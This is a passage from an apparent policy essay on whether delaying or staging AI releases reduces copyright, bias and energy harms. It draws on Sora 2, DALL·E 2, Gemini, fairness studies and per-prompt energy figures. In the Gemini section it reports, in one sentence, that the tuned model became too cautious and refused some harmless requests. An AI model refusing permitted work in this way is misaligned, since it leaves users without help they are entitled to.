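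Lawyers also disagree about whether a trained model is itself a copy. In November 2025, a Munich court held that OpenAI's models contained copies of song lyrics they had memorised. A week earlier, the High Court in London had held that Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy, because the model doesn't store the pictures it was trained on. If weights contain copies, publishing them gives those copies to everyone who downloads the file, so holding back open weights would prevent new infringement.

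### Sora 2's first days

OpenAI released Sora 2, a model that makes videos with sound, on 30 September 2025 (*Sora 2 is here*, 2025). Film studios and other rights holders had to opt out if they didn't want their characters to appear in users' videos. They couldn't opt out for all their works at once and had to report specific violations, according to eWeek's *OpenAI's Sora 2 Will Not Recreate Your Copyrighted Character*.

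Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor, said that many of the cartoon videos people made would infringe copyright, and that OpenAI was opening itself up to "quite a lot of copyright lawsuits" (CNBC's *AI Sam Altman and the Sora copyright gamble* (2025)). OpenAI backed down three days after launch, which Cartoon Brew attributes to a wave of criticism from Hollywood and other rights holders.

In *Sora update #1*, Altman promised controls closer to an opt-in that would let rights holders specify how people may use their characters or forbid it. He also planned to share revenue with rights holders who allowed this use, because users were making far more videos than OpenAI had expected, often for tiny audiences. He wrote that OpenAI had discussed all this at length before launch, but that with a product out "we can do more than just theorize".

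This is a fair defence of the revenue plan, since OpenAI could hardly have known how many videos people would make, but it is a poor defence of the opt-out rule. eWeek notes that creative industries had already largely opposed opt-outs for AI training. OpenAI was telling studios and talent agencies about the new rule around the time of the launch, and could have asked whether they would accept it and waited for their answer.

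OpenAI also limited early access to the Sora app to invited users in the United States and Canada. This did little for rights holders, because a few thousand users can make videos that millions of people watch elsewhere. For copyright, the rules on what the tool may produce matter more than the number of users.

In mid-October, the copyright lawyer Glenn Pudelka said early signs were that rights holders weren't opting in under the new rule, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *Sora 2 Copyright Calculations Highlight New Role for Agencies as Risk Whisperers*. In December, Disney agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI and to let Sora use its characters, PYMNTS reports, citing Reuters. OpenAI could have negotiated such a licence before launch, and a delay would have been useful if it had spent the time doing so. Sora has been unavailable since 26 April 2026, less than seven months after the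 rule changed.

### Secret training data

People can't easily claim compensation for copying they don't know about. Schmidt (2023), in *Calling it shut on OpenAI*, doubted that competition and safety were OpenAI's only reasons for keeping GPT-4's training data secret, because secrecy also makes a developer harder to sue.

Stability AI's experience supports him. It trained Stable Diffusion on LAION-5B, an open dataset, so artists could look up whether it included their pictures, and some sued. VICE's *OpenAI's GPT-4 Is Closed Source and Shrouded in Secrecy* contrasts this with GPT-4, whose secrecy made it harder for people to find out whether OpenAI had used their work. Reuel and colleagues suggest that legal worries are also a likely reason few developers have adopted standard documents for describing their datasets.

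The safety argument for secrecy is weak for copyright, because a list of the novels in a training set wouldn't help anyone build a weapon. A developer may be sensible to hide how it selected its data on dangerous pathogens, but it could still publish the rest. Competition is a more plausible reason for secrecy. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge that GPT-4 had been hard to build and that many companies wanted to do the same.

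The Like Company case shows how a lack of information about training data can weaken a claim. Szpunar advised the court not to answer the questions about training, partly because nothing supported the assumption that Google had trained Gemini on the publisher's articles. He still addressed them provisionally. Google may not have used the articles, but a publisher that can't see the training data will struggle to show whether it did.

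The authors suing Anthropic got further because the lawsuit gave their lawyers access to the company's records. Finding the owners was feasible once there was a list of books. For 99.5% of the books, the settlement's administrator sent potential claimants notices that were not returned as undeliverable, and by April 2026 people had claimed 91.3% of the books.

A law requiring developers to disclose their sources would let a novelist find out whether a developer had copied her book, which she couldn't learn from even a year of limited access.

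### Correcting bias in image generators

Undisclosed training data also makes a model's bias harder to predict. Schmidt's main complaint about GPT-4 was that people need to know which biases are built into a model to decide where not to use it. The developer can still correct some of a model's bias before most people get access.

In May 2022, Google withheld its image generator Imagen, partly because of bias. *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding*, by Saharia, Chan and colleagues, reports that in early tests Imagen tended to show people with lighter skin and to follow Western gender stereotypes when it pictured occupations. Part of the training data came from an uncurated web collection that the researchers knew contained pornography, racist slurs and stereotypes.

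The decision did little to protect the public from biased pictures, because Stability AI released Stable Diffusion three months later. Anyone could then download a generator trained on uncurated web images.

OpenAI's release of DALL·E 2 is the best example of staging reducing one of these harms. OpenAI opened the image generator to a limited group in April 2022, and early users reported biased pictures. In July, OpenAI changed the system so that requests for a person that didn't mention race or gender, such as "a firefighter", produced a wider range of people. Two days later, it began inviting up to a million people from the waiting list, which it dropped in September.

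This is a good example because OpenAI found the fault while only a small group had access, then changed the system and measured the result before letting in many more people. In its own evaluation, users were 12 times more likely after the change to say that the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds, though this relative figure doesn't show how common such pictures became.

The correction was also rather shallow, because OpenAI had changed the product but not the underlying model. Users worked out that the system was adding words to their prompts, because when they asked for a person holding a sign, words such as "black" or "female" sometimes appeared on it. If the weights were open, users could leave the extra words out.

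### When the correction goes wrong

Google made a similar correction in Gemini's image generator. In February 2024, users found that it put people of various races into historical scenes where they didn't belong, including pictures of German soldiers from 1943. Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people on 22 February, about three weeks after launching the feature.

Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president at Google, explained the next day that the company had tuned Gemini to show a range of people but had failed to account for cases that clearly shouldn't show a range. The model had also become too cautious and refused some harmless requests. Google brought the feature back in late August, starting with paying users.

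Google could have found this fault without the public's help. A tester with a list of 50 historical subjects would probably have noticed it within an hour. A developer can check that a correction works by asking for doctors and firefighters and seeing whether they vary, but it also has to ask for medieval English kings to see whether the correction goes too far.

The pause did limit the damage, and six months was long enough for serious repairs.

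### Measuring bias in real use

Users noticed the strange pictures quickly because each one was obviously wrong, but most bias is harder to see. If a chatbot gives women slightly less ambitious career advice than men, each user sees only their own answer, which may look perfectly reasonable. The bias becomes visible only when someone compares many answers, so a release won't reveal it unless the developer looks for it.

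Such comparisons can require a lot of data. Suppose a model recommends 50% of men and 48% of equally qualified women for an interview. To have an 80% chance of detecting this gap at the usual significance level, a tester would need about 9,800 applications from each group. That is far more than a few expert red-teamers could read, but a computer can run the test overnight on made-up applications.

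OpenAI made a similar comparison in *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024), by Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues. They took real ChatGPT requests, changed the user's name and had a language model compare the answers. They found no overall difference in quality between names associated with different genders or races. Where the name did change the answer, less than 1% of the differences reflected a harmful stereotype. Such stereotypes were more common in older models and most common in open-ended tasks such as writing a story.

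Deployment was useful here because real requests showed which tasks produced stereotypes. The evidence is limited, though, because names are only one clue to who someone is, and OpenAI used its own model as the judge, which agreed with human raters less often about race than about gender. OpenAI could also run such a test on a new model before release by replaying old requests.

More recent measurements show that a model's bias can depend heavily on the test setting. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), Karvonen and Marks tested language models as hiring assistants. Instructions not to discriminate worked in simple tests. When the researchers added realistic details, such as a company's description of its culture and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12% between groups, favouring Black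 over white candidates and women over men. A developer that ran only the simple tests might have released its model believing that the instructions prevented discrimination.

OpenAI measured a different kind of bias in *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (October 2025), estimating that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers in real use showed any sign of political bias. At a billion answers a day, that could still mean up to 100,000 biased answers. The average is also a poor guide to bias in answers to political questions, because most people ask ChatGPT about other things.

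Reuel and colleagues distinguish between a model's own tendencies, which a developer can often test without knowing how people will use it, and its effects on society, which depend on where people use it. A few extra months before release can help with the model's tendencies, but nobody can fully measure its social effects in advance. For example, a bank that uses a model to help decide on loans has to check who gets refused, however long the developer tested the model.

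### Energy spent before and after release

*Misinformation by Omission* (Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues, 2025) reports that the first and largest stage of training took between 0.8 and 3,500 megawatt-hours for models whose energy figures are public. The higher figure is for Meta's Llama 4 Scout. Retraining and retesting a model during a delay uses some more energy, though it may well be worth it.

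Cancelling a release saves the energy that running the model would have used, but it can also waste the energy that went into training. OpenAI planned to use the base model of GPT-6.1 Astra for research, which would avoid some of this waste.

Limited access does hold down the energy from use for a time. Google's *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (2025) gives a basis for estimating how much. It found that the median text prompt in the Gemini app used 0.24 watt-hours, less than nine seconds of television. For a billion such prompts a day, the calculation is:

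0.24 watt-hours × 1,000,000,000 prompts × 365 days ≈ 88 gigawatt-hours a year

The world's data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, according to International Energy Agency figures that Enlit World reported in April 2026. The billion daily prompts would account for about 0.02% of that. But every 15 days they would use as much energy as the main training stage of Llama 4 Scout, so running a popular model soon takes more energy than training it.

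Delaying a model saves less energy than the model would have used, because people keep asking questions and can use other models instead. Suppose that a six-month delay keeps a model from answering a billion prompts a day. This would save about 44 gigawatt-hours if nobody used anything else, but only about 7 if people sent the same prompts to an older model that used 0.20 watt-hours each. If the older model were less efficient than the new one, the delay would increase energy use. This could easily happen, since Google reports that its energy use per median prompt fell 33-fold in a year.

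A developer may also use the spare chips for other work. In a 2025 post, Altman wrote that OpenAI would have to choose which projects to prioritise if it were short of computing capacity. A company short of capacity would probably use chips freed by a restricted release to train its next model. The restriction would then not reduce the company's electricity use.

### What the per-prompt figure leaves out

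Google's figure counts the main AI chips, supporting processors, idle backup machines and cooling. But it excludes training, data storage, the internet connection and the user's own device. It also covers only text prompts in one app, so it doesn't measure the impact of making videos.

Total energy use depends on the average per prompt, which may be far above the median. If 99 prompts use 0.24 watt-hours each and one long research task uses 100, the median is still 0.24 but the average is about 1.24, roughly five times as much. The 88 gigawatt-hour figure could therefore be much too low for a service whose users run long tasks. Agents that work for hours were common by late 2026, so a 2025 figure for a single text prompt is a poor guide to AI's total energy use.

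In another 2025 post, Altman wrote that the average ChatGPT query uses 0.34 watt-hours, but he didn't explain what that figure included. At that rate, a billion queries a day would use about 124 gigawatt-hours a year.

Short text answers use too little energy to explain the scale of new data center construction. Altman wrote that he wants a factory that can produce a gigawatt of AI infrastructure every week. One gigawatt of infrastructure running non-stop for a year uses 8.76 terawatt-hours, 100 times as much as a billion Gemini prompts a day would use over the same year. Developers plan these sites long before they know when a given model will be released, so the date of one release hardly affects how many they build.

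### Missing environmental figures

Luccioni and colleagues examined 754 notable AI models from 2010 to early 2025. Direct disclosure of energy use or emissions peaked in 2022, when developers gave some figures for 10% of that year's models, then fell sharply as more of the leading models became commercial products. By early 2025, developers of most new models published nothing that outsiders could use to estimate the models' environmental impact.

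They also found that in May 2025, 84% of the use on OpenRouter, a service that gives software developers access to many models, went to models with no environmental disclosure. Another 14% went to models with enough information for an estimate, and 2% to models with direct figures. OpenRouter's customers aren't typical of everyone who uses AI, but most of them couldn't choose a model by its emissions.

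The secrecy can hurt developers too. Luccioni and colleagues checked 100 news articles on ChatGPT's energy use and found that 53 claimed it used about 3 watt-hours per request or ten times as much as a Google search. They traced the claim to a 2009 figure for web searches and a rough remark by the chairman of Google's parent company, who had no connection to OpenAI. Three watt-hours is nearly nine times the figure Altman later gave. If OpenAI had published a documented figure at launch, journalists would have had less reason to repeat a guess.

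Disclosure was still poor in 2026. *The environmental impacts of AI* (2026), a policy primer, states that transparency isn't a priority for many AI companies. An interviewee in *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's environmental risks, complained that researchers "can't really dig deeper" because so much of the information is proprietary.

The primer considers ambitious international regulation unrealistic for now and recommends environmental labels and indicators instead. In 2025, France, the United Nations Environment Programme and the International Telecommunication Union launched a voluntary coalition that offers tools for measuring and reporting the footprint of AI systems. Labels would help customers compare models, but a company with bad figures has little reason to publish them. A requirement to report energy use would work better, particularly if it also covered training and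 applied even to models the developer never released.

| Harm | When it arises | What a delay can change | Measure that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying works for training | Before release | Nothing | Licences, lawful sources and disclosure of training data |
| Output that copies works or replaces articles | In use | Postpones it and allows time for filters and licences | Opt-in rules, filters and payment |
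| Biased answers and pictures | Learned in training, harmful in use | Allows time to test and correct the system | Realistic tests before release and checks for overcorrection |
| Discrimination in real decisions | In use | Little, though a small trial may reveal some of it | Checks by the organisation using the model |
| Energy for training | Before release | Nothing, and retraining adds to it | Mandatory reporting and cleaner electricity |
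| Energy from use | In use | Postpones some of it, unless people or chips switch to other models | Efficient models and energy labels |
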